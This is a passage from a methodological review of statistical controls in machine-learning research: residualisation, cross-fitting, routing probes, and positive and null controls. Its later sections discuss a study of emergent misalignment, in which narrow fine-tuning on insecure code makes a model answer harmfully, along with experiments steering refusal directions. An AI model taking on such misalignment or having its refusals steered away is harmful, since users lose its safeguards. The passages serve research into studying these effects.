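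Residualising x as well removes the shrinkage. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing the residuals of y on the residuals of x gives the same slope for x as regressing y on x and all the nuisance features together. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it is crucial to residualise the tested feature, but not the target.

Including the nuisance features leaves only 49 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise (200 examples minus 151 coefficients). If x and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope is about 0.14, twice what it would be without nuisance features. Regression software given only the residuals will use 199 degrees of freedom. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the correction. Without it, the reported standard error is half the correct size, and a two-sided 5% test has a false positive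 rate of about 33%.

Residualising only the target shrinks both the slope and its standard error, so the p-value is still about right when x is independent of the nuisance features. But the researcher sees a quarter of the true effect and may dismiss it as too small to matter.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting also removes the shrinkage. As in cross-validation, the data is split into folds, and each example's residual comes from a nuisance model fitted on the other folds. An example's own noise then can't influence its nuisance prediction, which prevents what *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) calls "own observation bias".

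But each nuisance model now has fewer training examples, a drawback that *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) also points out. With five folds, each model fits 150 coefficients to 160 examples, which is close to where unregularised least squares performs worst. The table gives the results for independent Gaussian features and a small true slope.

| Procedure (n = 200, p = 150) | Average estimate as a share of the true slope | Standard error |
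|---|---|---|
| No nuisance features to remove | 1 | 0.07 |
| Residualise the target only, in-sample | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| Residualise target and feature, in-sample | 1 | 0.14 |
| Residualise the target only, five-fold cross-fitting | 1 | 0.30 |
| Residualise the target only, ten-fold cross-fitting | 1 | 0.18 |

Five-fold cross-fitting gives the right slope on average, but its standard error is twice that of the in-sample method that residualises both variables. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) reports the same problem with 8,000 text features and 2,400 examples. Unregularised cross-fitted least squares lowered the score on the slice of data under study by 0.140 because the nuisance predictions were mostly noise. Ridge regression and two other regularised methods preserved the paper's positive results.

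Regularisation leaves some nuisance influence in the target, so residualising the tested feature too is safer. This makes the slope much less sensitive to small errors in either nuisance model, a property called orthogonality. In the examples in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), cross-fitting brought relatively little benefit without orthogonality.

Brain-imaging researchers face the same choice. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* advises against removing confounds from training and test data together. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* predicted sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age. Its estimates were closer to performance on new data when the adjustment was fitted within cross-validation.

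A researcher can directly measure how much the adjustment itself lowers performance. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) repeats its cross-fitted adjustment with the nuisance rows shuffled, so that they no longer match the examples. Any drop in AUROC then comes from fitting and subtracting irrelevant features. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) removes the part of a model's activations that static word embeddings predict and, as a similar check, also removes random subspaces that hold the same share of the variance.

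### False gains in routing probes

Some image classifiers route each input, for instance by choosing which expert subnetwork processes it or how much weight to give earlier layers. Measurements of this routing often improve probes that predict whether the classifier is right. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing carries information about errors that the classifier's outputs don't. The study covered 68 training runs in 22 families and summarised the routing for each image with 8 to 23 numbers, one per layer.

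Gains were measured mainly in log loss, the average of −ln(q) in nats, where q is the probability the probe assigned to the actual outcome. In six of the models, a predictor using only the classifier's confidence had a log loss of 0.18 to 0.51 nats, so a gain of 0.005 nats is an improvement of roughly 1% to 3%.

In a zero-dose test, Liang and colleagues kept the real outputs and routing but drew new correctness labels from a function of confidence alone, so routing could add no information about correctness beyond confidence. A small neural network still showed a gain over the confidence baseline in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe showed none.

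A badly fitted baseline caused the false gains. The software saved the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss. When every network trained for 100 epochs, the saved version came from epoch 18 on average for the baseline and epoch 37 for the probe with routing. The baseline's log loss was 0.0264 nats higher than that of the function that generated the labels. Saving the version with the lowest validation log loss instead cut this excess to 0.0007 nats and reduced the number of false gains from 50 in 120 to zero. In a second implementation, replacing routing with random numbers produced 80 false gains in 120 under the accuracy rule and none under the log-loss rule.

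Even with unlimited data, a baseline probe can also be too simple to use all the information in its input. Liang and colleagues give the example of an output O that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the chance of a correct answer depends on O². Adding R = O² to a linear probe on O improves it by 0.0257 nats, even though R contains no information beyond O.

### Injecting a routing signal

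To measure sensitivity, Liang and colleagues replaced the real routing with

R = λ(T − η)e₁ + ε.

T is 1 if the classifier is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It is simulated from η, the probability of a correct answer given the outputs. Subtracting η leaves only the part of T that the outputs don't predict. The vector e₁ puts the signal in the first routing feature, and ε is independent standard normal noise in every feature. λ was chosen so that an ideal predictor would gain a specified number of nats. For a gain of 0.01 nats, λ was 0.38 in a model with 22 routing features and 0.57 in one with 8.

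The table shows the neural-network probe after the correction to log-loss selection, with 5,000 test examples and 20 repeats per row.

| Routing features | Injected gain (nats) | Average measured gain | Detected by direct comparison | Detected by conditional permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −0.0090 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 8 | 0.0049 | −0.0040 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 8 | 0.0098 | +0.0009 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
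| 22 | 0 | −0.0126 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 22 | 0.0051 | −0.0078 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 22 | 0.0102 | −0.0027 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The measured gain rises by almost exactly the injected amount, but it is −0.009 or −0.013 when nothing is injected. Adding routing features makes the network harder to fit, and the baseline avoids this difficulty because it has zeros in their place. The resulting probe-fitting bias completely hides a real signal of 0.005 nats. Liang and colleagues don't separate how much of the bias comes from estimation error, regularisation or incomplete training.

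The conditional permutation test avoids most of this bias. It reassigns the routing values between images 79 times, approximately preserving their relationship to the outputs, and refits the probe each time. Every refit has the same number of features that look informative and a similar fitting bias, so the bias largely cancels when the original fit is compared with the refits. The test is exact only if the researcher knows how routing depends on the outputs. Liang and colleagues had to estimate this, and the test flagged 59 of 3,840 evaluations in which routing added nothing.

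### Why component power is not enough

No family passed the audit's original rule, which required real routing to beat zeros, shuffled routing and random numbers, each on two measures of prediction error and in at least two training runs.

An earlier benchmark measured the power of each comparison separately for a linear probe. It used five sample sizes from 500 to 10,000, six injected gains from 0 to 0.01 nats, and 200 repeats per setting. With 10,000 examples, the comparison with zeros reached 80% power at injected gains of about 0.003 to 0.005 nats, and the comparison with shuffled routing reached it at about 0.0027 to 0.0035 nats.

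These figures don't determine the power of the combined rule. If three comparisons each have 80% power, all three could pass as often as 80% of the time or as rarely as 40%, depending on whether they fail on the same samples. Liang and colleagues had saved only the separate detection rates, so they could calculate limits on the joint rate but not the rate itself. With 10,000 examples, the upper limit on joint power first reaches 80% at 0.0049 nats for 22 routing features and at 0.0030 nats for 8. The signal needed for 80% joint power is at least that large and could be much larger. The benchmark also simulated single runs, so it doesn't cover the requirement for agreement between training runs.

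In a later benchmark, they recorded joint outcomes for a simpler pair of tests. With a linear probe and 5,000 test examples, the conditional permutation test detected an injected signal of 0.005 nats in 95.5% of repeats for one model and 100% for the other. When real routing also had to beat random numbers, those rates fell to 66.5% and 81%. At 0.002 nats, the added requirement lowered the rates from 43% and 64.5% to 11% and 22%.

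The positive control was easier to pass than the real test. It added four output features to the classifier's confidence and passed in all 22 families, with gains of 0.0037 to 0.0189 nats. By a standard approximation, fitting L extra weights on n training examples raises held-out loss by an average of L/(2n) nats. In five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 examples, that is 0.00025 nats for four features and 0.0014 for 22 features, so overfitting reduced the control's measured gain much less than it did for most of the routing probes.

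One family, with 22 routing features, shows how the rule could miss a real effect. With a linear probe and confidence as the baseline, it had the largest contrast with shuffled routing, 0.0021 nats, which was detected in all three training runs. Its gain over zeros was only 0.0011 nats and was not detected in any run. In the simulations, the comparison with zeros detected a true gain of 0.002 nats 7% of the time, against 25.5% for the comparison with shuffled routing. So the family would probably have failed the rule even if its routing added 0.002 nats of information. On a separate split of the real data, it also passed the conditional permutation test in all three runs.

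Across all families, that test found replicated evidence in 12 of 176 combinations of family, probe and baseline. Eight of these held up under two alternative models of how routing depends on the outputs, but none met the extra requirement of beating random numbers.

### Matching checkpoints by their future behaviour

Truong asked whether two checkpoints, saved states of a network during training, can be matched by how they will respond to a change in training. The networks were one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. The change tripled the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, for 200 steps. The response was the resulting difference in log test loss, measured 500 steps after the checkpoint. This response was highly reproducible, since differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the combined variance from checkpoints and repeated continuations on 114 fresh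 checkpoints.

Truong used 148 checkpoints from 15 pairs of runs to test whether 15 descriptors of the weights, activations and gradients added information to a baseline of weight norm, training loss and test loss. The descriptors did add information within a run. After adjustment for the baseline, they predicted deviations in the response with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 on held-out runs.

A harder task was to match each checkpoint with a partner from a different run that would respond similarly. Adding the descriptors reduced the average difference in response between partners by 16.1%. Truong also ran 100 placebo versions. Each took the part of the descriptors that the baseline couldn't predict and shuffled it between runs. The placebos' median reduction was 12.9%, and 30% of them did at least as well as the real descriptors. Much of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from descriptors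 helping the model make better use of the baseline, as R does in the O² example.

To check whether the matching test could detect a real signal, Truong took the part of the response that the baseline couldn't predict and added it to all 15 descriptors. The dose, or amount added, is in standard deviations of each descriptor's own unpredicted part.

| Dose | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
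| Reduction in response difference | 16.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 27.2% | 34.6% | 32.5% |

The reduction falls at the highest dose as well as at 0.25. Each checkpoint is matched only to its nearest partner, so a small change in distances can switch the partner and raise or lower the result.

The p-value against the placebo versions was 0.197 at a dose of 0.5 and 0.016 at doses of 1 and above. These values round from 12/61 and 1/61, which suggests 60 placebo runs per dose, none of which matched the result at the higher doses. But each dose was analyzed only once, on the same 148 checkpoints, so the results don't give a detection rate or a minimum detectable effect at 80% power.

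### What the null results exclude

Truong converted the doses to a common scale, on which the detection threshold was 0.710 and the real descriptors' signal was 0.092. An injected signal therefore had to be about 7.7 times as strong as the descriptors' signal before the test could distinguish it from placebo.

The gap between the detectable signal and the real one may be wider than it appears. At a dose of 1, the injected signal adds as much variance as the original residual has, so its correlation with the combined residual would be about 0.71. If the common scale is essentially this correlation, the detectable signal makes up half of each descriptor's unpredicted variance, while the real one makes up less than 1%.

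Truong argues that the injection makes simple insensitivity an unlikely explanation for the null result. That holds for signals at or above the threshold, and Truong makes no claim about weaker ones. But the descriptors' signal was far below the threshold, so the matching test could have missed it even if it carried over perfectly between runs. The result rules out little beyond a very strong shared signal in one kind of small network.

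The routing audit covers much smaller effects but doesn't establish an exclusion limit for its original rule. The figures of 0.0049 and 0.0030 nats are lower bounds on the 80% point, so the rule would often miss smaller signals and might not reliably detect larger ones. The two studies' limits aren't directly comparable, because one is in nats of prediction error and the other is relative to the spread of the descriptors. Each result comes from a single preprint.

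A confidence interval can give a clearer answer. *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026) tested whether a model uses most the parts of an image that it retains in most detail. It injected synthetic effects to calculate power, and also reported upper limits on the correlation of about 0.06 for one model and 0.01 for another. These limits apply to noisy measurements, since the measure of use had a consistency of only 0.12 between models. If that is treated as its reliability, Spearman's correction raises the limits to about 0.17 and 0.03.

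### Linear injections and non-linear signals

Under the formula for R, the injected routing signal makes the log-odds of a correct answer rise linearly with the first routing feature, which is the kind of relationship a linear probe is designed to find. The measured power therefore applies to a linear signal in a single feature.

Suppose instead that the first routing feature has a mean of zero whether the classifier is right or wrong, but a standard deviation of 1 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong. Extreme values in either direction then indicate an error. A predictor that uses the feature's absolute value has an AUROC of 0.70, but a linear probe on the feature has an AUROC of 0.50 no matter how many examples it is trained on. The linear injection could still show 100% power on the same data.

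A more flexible probe changes which signals are detectable, but it also increases the fitting penalty, as the neural network's starting point of −0.009 to −0.013 nats showed. A researcher could test whether such a probe detects changes in spread by increasing the spread of a routing feature whenever the simulated classifier is wrong. The resulting detection curve would apply only to that kind of signal.

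Truong's injection is also an easy case because it adds the same signal to all 15 descriptors, which moves every distance consistently. A signal in only one descriptor would probably have to be stronger for the matching test to detect it, and a non-linear signal might not affect the distances at all.

Adjusting for nuisance variables by linear residualising removes only their linear influence. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* therefore tested whether a linear probe and three non-linear probes could recover each nuisance variable from the residuals. The linear probe performed at chance in every task, as expected after a linear adjustment, so only the non-linear probes could detect any remaining influence.

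## What a positive control can and cannot certify

A positive control tests only the steps after the known signal enters. Four studies from 2026 used controls that cover very different parts of an experiment. One of them, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examines the tests that researchers and automated discovery systems use to decide which findings to accept.

| Study | Known case | What the control tests |
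|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Directions for moral content | Whether a projection score can distinguish them from random directions at a given token |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Synthetic quadratic and quartic curves | Whether the fitting step recovers the right exponent |
| *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | Altered activations, and a model trained to report the alterations | Whether an alteration leaves a trace, and whether the whole pipeline registers a correct report |
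| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | Directions computed from the gradient of a word's score | Whether an ablation test detects a direction that affects a particular word |

### A position where known directions look random

Reblitz-Richardson ran a subspace test on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to find out whether the directions for refusal and moral judgment lie within the part of the activations that represents moral content. The test used a three-dimensional subspace built from mean-difference directions for moral content. Each direction's score was the length of its projection onto that subspace, from 0 if it was orthogonal to the subspace to 1 if it lay entirely inside.

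For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out one moral direction at a time and scored it the same way. The study also scored random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. The positive control failed at the last control token, where the moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. If the refusal direction had scored 0.3 there, that would not have shown that refusal has nothing to do with moral content, because the moral directions didn't stand out from the random ones either.

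The random scores are high because the activations vary in few dimensions at that token. If variance is spread evenly over D dimensions, a random direction has on average k/D of its squared length inside a given k-dimensional subspace, so its typical score is about √(k/D). For k = 3, that is 0.03 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.45 with the 14.7 effective dimensions measured at OLMo's last control token.

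The moral directions scored about as high as typical random directions, which should score about 0.45, and this makes the test useless at that position. Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral directions as projecting below the random ones, but 0.557 is the 95th percentile of the random scores.

### Participation ratio

The figure of 14.7 is a participation ratio, the measure used earlier to show the effect of rescaling. The ratio is D when D directions have equal variance and the rest have none. If one direction has variance 100 and 99 others have variance 1, it is only 3.9, even though the activations vary in 100 dimensions.

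The table gives the ratios that Reblitz-Richardson measured, along with the typical random score for a three-dimensional subspace by the formula above.

| Model | Ratio at the last control token | Typical random score | Ratio for the request text | Typical random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 0.45 | 40.4 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.59 | 32.7 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.54 | 26.7 | 0.34 |
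| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 0.56 | Not measured | – |

A score of 0.45 would be well above the typical random score for OLMo's request text but unremarkable at the last control token.

This failure comes from the geometry of the activations, so a larger sample would not fix it. More prompts would give more precise estimates of the moral directions, but the activations would still vary in about 15 effective dimensions, and random directions would still score around 0.45. Sampling error may have lowered the moral directions' scores, and a split-half comparison could check this. Even with perfect estimates, only a direction with a projection above 0.557 would stand out from random ones.

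Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance didn't help much either. It lowered the cutoff only to 0.52, because no single coordinate was responsible. The largest held 0.2% of the variance at that token.

A low participation ratio is a useful warning, but it can't replace the positive control. In GPT-OSS-20B, the control passed despite a low ratio, with the moral directions scoring 0.53 against a random null of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the comparison between known and random directions as the deciding check. The ratio also needs a reference point. One option is the ratio computed after shuffling each coordinate independently across texts, which keeps each coordinate's variance but removes its correlations with the others. In all four models, the ratios at the last control token were 4% to 8% of this reference.

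At such positions, Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing two directions by their cosine instead of projecting them onto a subspace. The cosine between the refusal and judgment directions had a magnitude of about 0.10 in OLMo, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. The 95th percentiles for random pairs were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.51. These results count against a strong overlap, but they don't support Reblitz-Richardson's further interpretation that the directions are actively separated. If the random cosines are roughly normal, about a third of random pairs in OLMo, a quarter in Llama and most in Qwen would have cosines as small as those measured.

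A different geometric failure occurred away from the control token. In Qwen, almost every random direction pointed largely along the coordinate that dominates the variance, and the 95th percentile of the random projection scores rose to 0.92. Rescaling makes such a null usable, but the result can depend on the repair chosen. In one test, refusal scored 0.20 after rescaling, above the control directions at 0.10. Removing the dominant coordinates instead gave refusal a score of 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or the token position when the two repairs disagree. All of these results come from one research programme, which demonstrated each failure in only one or two models.

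### A control that tests only the fitting step

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* studied why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. One hypothesis was that the original model has an unusually flat direction, along which its behaviour hardly changes at first, so fine-tuning could easily move the model along it.

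To look for one, the study moved the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct different distances along a direction. The loss at each distance was how far the model's output probabilities had shifted from the original. Near the starting point, the loss grows roughly as a power of the distance the weights moved. Doubling that distance multiplies the loss by 4 if the exponent is 2, as at an ordinary minimum, and by 16 if it is 4.

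The planted quadratic and quartic curves gave exponents of 2.00 and 4.00. The persona core, eight directions taken from the weight changes in models that had become misaligned, gave 2.001, and eight random directions gave 2.002.

The planted curves show that the fitting step can identify a quartic when it receives one, but not that the rest of the procedure would give it one if the model had a flat direction. The researcher could have chosen the wrong directions or an unsuitable range of distances, or rounding could have erased very small changes in the loss. The study limits its conclusion to flat directions that the instrument can measure, and describes any others as "not excluded, only unmeasured".

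Within that limit, the result is quite precise. If the loss is the sum of a quadratic term and a quartic term, an exponent of 2.001 means that the quartic term contributes only about 0.05% of the loss at the distances measured. The direction is therefore not a nearly flat one that narrowly missed a threshold.

A researcher could extend the control into the model without finding a real flat direction. If moving the weights by t along a direction raises the loss in proportion to t², moving them by t² raises it in proportion to t⁴. Running the usual procedure with these squared steps should therefore give an exponent of 4. This would test the weight changes, the model's computation, the numerical precision and the fitting step together, but it still wouldn't test the choice of direction.

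A control on one part of an experiment can also help locate a fault. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment with erratic refusal results, Reblitz-Richardson found that the same intervention shifted moral judgment consistently, so the intervention was working and the problem was the refusal measure.

### What random directions add

The random core in the persona study shows what result the procedure gives for arbitrary directions in the real model. It is not a positive control, because nobody planted an effect in it. Both cores had an exponent of about 2, so the persona core's exponent isn't unusual. But the random core doesn't show that the procedure can detect a flat direction.

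The random core was more useful for a second measurement, a coefficient that estimates how much of the surrounding weight space has a low loss. For eight directions, the coefficient should be 4 at an ordinary minimum, 2 if the loss is quartic in every direction, and close to 0 if the loss is flat. The persona core scored 0.0006, but this isn't strong evidence of flatness because the random core scored even lower, at 0.00006. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes both values to the estimator, which uses an artificial spring to keep its search near the starting point. The spring was so strong compared with the model's own curvature that the coefficient would have been close to 0 for almost any direction.

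The random core also helped interpret a participation ratio. The study applied the same formula to the curvatures of the eight directions in each core and got 3.55 for the persona core and 7.12 for the random core. A low ratio could mean some directions have gone flat or a few have become much steeper. If eight directions have equal curvature, the ratio is 8. Flattening four completely lowers it to 4, and making one six times as steep lowers it to 3.9.

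The individual curvatures supported the second explanation. The persona core's total curvature was 6.9 times that of the random core, and even its flattest direction was steeper than the flattest random one. The higher curvature may not be specific to misalignment, because the study didn't measure the directions that harmless fine-tuning changes.

A random control can rule out only explanations based on properties it shares with the real case. In another experiment, the persona study removed a persona subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. But the study didn't match the two subspaces for how much of the model's activity they carried, so removing the persona subspace may have had a larger effect partly because it carried more of that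 activity.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tried to match random and targeted changes by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities. It succeeded in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the average effects were 0.231 and 0.234 on the study's measure of divergence. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the random change had about 40% more effect than the targeted one. In the other six models, it standardised only the length of the random vector.

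Reblitz-Richardson reports that a control with random directions overturned an earlier result. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for harmfulness had seemed to flip 23% of its replies between refusing and complying. In a later test against random vectors of the same length, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies. The 95th percentile of the share of replies flipped by random directions was 61% at one of the two lengths tested and 83% at the other. The share of flipped replies therefore couldn't be used to show that the harmfulness direction was special.

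### A known-positive model tests the whole pipeline

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* altered a model's activations and asked the model whether anything had changed. In matched sham trials, it asked the same question without altering anything. None of the eight models could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial. In the largest test, with 11,216 pairs of trials from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. An equivalence test put it below 0.5015. For yes-or-no answers, this means the models reported a change at most 0.3 percentage points more often in altered trials than in sham trials.

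The models might have failed because the alterations left no usable trace in later activations, or the pipeline might have failed to register correct reports. The study used a separate positive control for each possibility.

To check for a trace, it fitted a linear probe on 144 activation vectors from altered and unaltered runs and tested it on 48 others. At layer 16, where the alteration was made, accuracy was 95.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75.0% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. New probes at layers 20 and 24 made no errors in either model, so the information was still available closer to the output. With only 48 test vectors, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

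To check the pipeline, the study fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report one kind of alteration, in which a random direction replaced the layer-16 activations at the first three tokens. Training used 400 directions, and the test used 100 new ones. The fine-tuned model reported a change in all 100 altered trials and none of the 100 sham trials, so the true error rate is probably below 3%.

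This known-positive model tests much more of the experiment than the planted curves do. Its result depends on altering the activations, running the model, asking the question, interpreting the answer and scoring it, and an error in any of those steps could have lowered the result. Together, the two controls make it unlikely that the null result at this site came from a missing trace or a broken pipeline. They don't show that the original models have any hidden ability to introspect, because the fine-tuning may have created that ability.

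#### What the trained model leaves untested

A model with perfect scores can't show how well the pipeline would detect a weak ability. A researcher could make a series of weaker known-positive models by scaling down the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models would report only some of the alterations, giving a detection curve instead of a single perfect score.

The fine-tuned model also answered every question in the required format, so it couldn't test how the scoring handles unreadable answers. The original models gave many of them. In a second set of experiments, 14.4% of answers were unreadable after an alteration and 11.1% after a sham. The main analysis discarded any pair with an unreadable answer.

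The treatment of unreadable answers affected the result more than the models' reports did. The study measured detection with d′, the z-score of the report rate in altered trials minus the z-score of the rate in sham trials. In the largest test, discarding unreadable answers gave a d′ of 0.004, and counting them as failures to report a change gave −0.122. Neither result suggests that the models can detect alterations, but the narrow bound on AUROC applies only to trials with readable answers.

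The control covers only the channel that the researchers trained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "no change" in every readable trial of one experiment, so its yes-or-no answers carried no information. But its stated confidence in those answers averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham, and distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). This was the largest of eight estimates, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* didn't correct for that selection. If the effect is real, the null result applies to the model's answers about a change but not to its stated confidence.

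### Pass criteria can be wrong too

The linear probes in the introspection study failed the study's pass criterion, even though the result was sound. The study shuffled the labels, refitted the probe and recorded how far its accuracy was from 50%. The criterion required the largest deviation across all shuffles to be below 10 percentage points.

With 48 test vectors, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a single shuffle has nearly a one-in-five chance of deviating by more than 10 points. A sound procedure would therefore fail about two times in three with five shuffles, and almost certainly with 200. The study's largest deviations were 12.5 and 10.4 points with five shuffles and 22.9 and 20.8 points with 200, close to what chance predicts.

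The criterion gets harder to pass as the researcher runs more shuffles, because the largest of many random values tends to grow with their number. The real score should be compared with the distribution of shuffled scores. The real probes scored 45.8 and 25.0 points above chance, while the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was 12.5 points. None of the 200 shuffles matched either real score. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* left the failure in its released files and explained why the criterion was wrong, which is better than quietly replacing the criterion after seeing the result.

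Reblitz-Richardson describes a criterion that was too lenient. One analysis split the signal that OLMo writes along its refusal direction into contributions from individual components, which should add up to the total if the split is correct. The original criterion required only that the sum be at least 90% of the total, so the analysis passed with 305%. OLMo normalises the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, and the analysis had left out that step. Including it gave 99.99%. The new criterion requires a sum between 90% and 110%.

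### Tests that accept empty answers

A test can pass every positive control and still be useless if it also accepts cases with no real content. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics. Researchers often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and they commonly require that the future values of those variables be predictable from their current values. A description that sets every variable to zero is perfectly predictable, whatever the system does. This empty description passed the test for 124 of 129 published chaotic systems.

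The study also used simpler systems built to have known answers. The prediction test accepted all 24 correct descriptions, so a researcher who ran only positive controls would have thought it worked perfectly. It also accepted 47 of 72 empty or incorrect ones. The study then added a requirement that the description preserve information about quantities chosen in advance. The combined test still accepted all 24 correct descriptions and rejected all 72 others.

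A similar problem affects comparisons between neural networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of activations are overall, but doesn't depend on any proposed mapping between them. In the study, randomly rotating a mapping between two language models lowered the median R² for predicting one model's activations from the other's from 0.82 to −0.96, while CKA stayed at 0.61.

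The study accepted a mapping if either R² or CKA was above 0.5. In protein models, this rule accepted the positive controls in all six evaluations, but it also accepted 12 of 15 false mappings. A better test changed one model's activations, carried the change through the mapping and checked whether the second model's output changed in the same way. This test rejected all 15 false mappings and still accepted the positive controls.

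### When the positive control is invalid

Positive controls assume that the researcher has created the intended effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found that this assumption can fail badly.

The study trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at two layers each. It labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. It then removed the feature's contribution to the activations and compared the increase in prediction loss for that token with the increase elsewhere:

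S = (increase for the token − increase elsewhere) / standard error of the difference.

A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and the loss for its token had increased. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that had similar activity but different labels. The other 55% might have had no specific effect on their tokens, or the test might have missed it.

As a positive control, the study calculated the gradient of each token's score with respect to the residual stream, which is the direction in which a small change raises the score most. Ablating that direction should harm predictions of that token more than predictions elsewhere. A result had the wrong sign if the reverse happened.

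| Model and layer | Gradient directions tested | Detected | Wrong sign | Real features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

One possible reason for the wrong signs is that the gradient describes the effect of adding a direction, while ablation removes the component already present. If an activation has a negative component along the gradient, removing that component moves the activation in the direction that raises the token's score. Another possible reason is that the direction matters more for other tokens. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

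At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the problem seems to lie mostly with the positive control. The test detected only 7% of the gradient directions, but it passed 42% of the real features and only 2% of the matched control features. A test that couldn't detect anything would have passed both groups of features at similar rates.

#### Choosing which controls to keep

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used the positive control only where fewer than 10% of results had the wrong sign. That left the two Pythia-160M settings, where the test detected 90% of the gradient directions. Any cutoff between 0% and 19% would have kept the same two settings.

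S determines both whether the control is valid and whether the test detects it. A result has the wrong sign when S is negative and counts as a detection when S is above 1.96, so excluding settings with many negative values tends to leave settings with many high values. If the test is less sensitive in some settings, this exclusion rule could remove the evidence of that. The study reports that its 90% detection rate is conditional on the rule.

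Across all four settings, the detection rate was 61%. This rate affects how to interpret the features that failed. In the two settings that the study kept, 40% of real features passed. If the test detects 90% of real effects and almost never gives false positives, about 44% of those features have a specific effect. With all four settings, where 45% passed and the detection rate was 61%, the estimate would be 74%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the first uses a detection rate from selected settings and the second includes controls that didn't work as intended.

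Even the valid controls may be easier to detect than real features, since the gradient is chosen for its effect on the token's score. The study also activated features where they were normally inactive. Of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test, 100 passed this one, so some of those failures may have been false negatives. But the activation test had no matched control features, so some of the 100 could be false positives.

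A separate measurement would check validity more fairly. A researcher could use half of the text to confirm that ablating each gradient direction lowers the intended token's score, then calculate S on the other half. Directions that passed the first check, including those from Pythia-410M, would stay in the analysis whatever their value of S. Misses among these directions would then be evidence about the test's sensitivity, at least for effects as strong as theirs.

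Sometimes a failed positive control means that the researcher can't draw any conclusion. In a smaller experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined a tool that labels the different lines of thought in a language model's written reasoning. Its positive control joined two separate solutions to the same problem, which the tool should have recorded as a change of approach. The AUROC for distinguishing these joined solutions from ordinary ones was only 0.39. The study had replaced the tool's 27-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one to fit its hardware, and the smaller model rarely recorded a change. Scrambled and mismatched reasoning also scored close to chance, but the study did not count this against the original tool.
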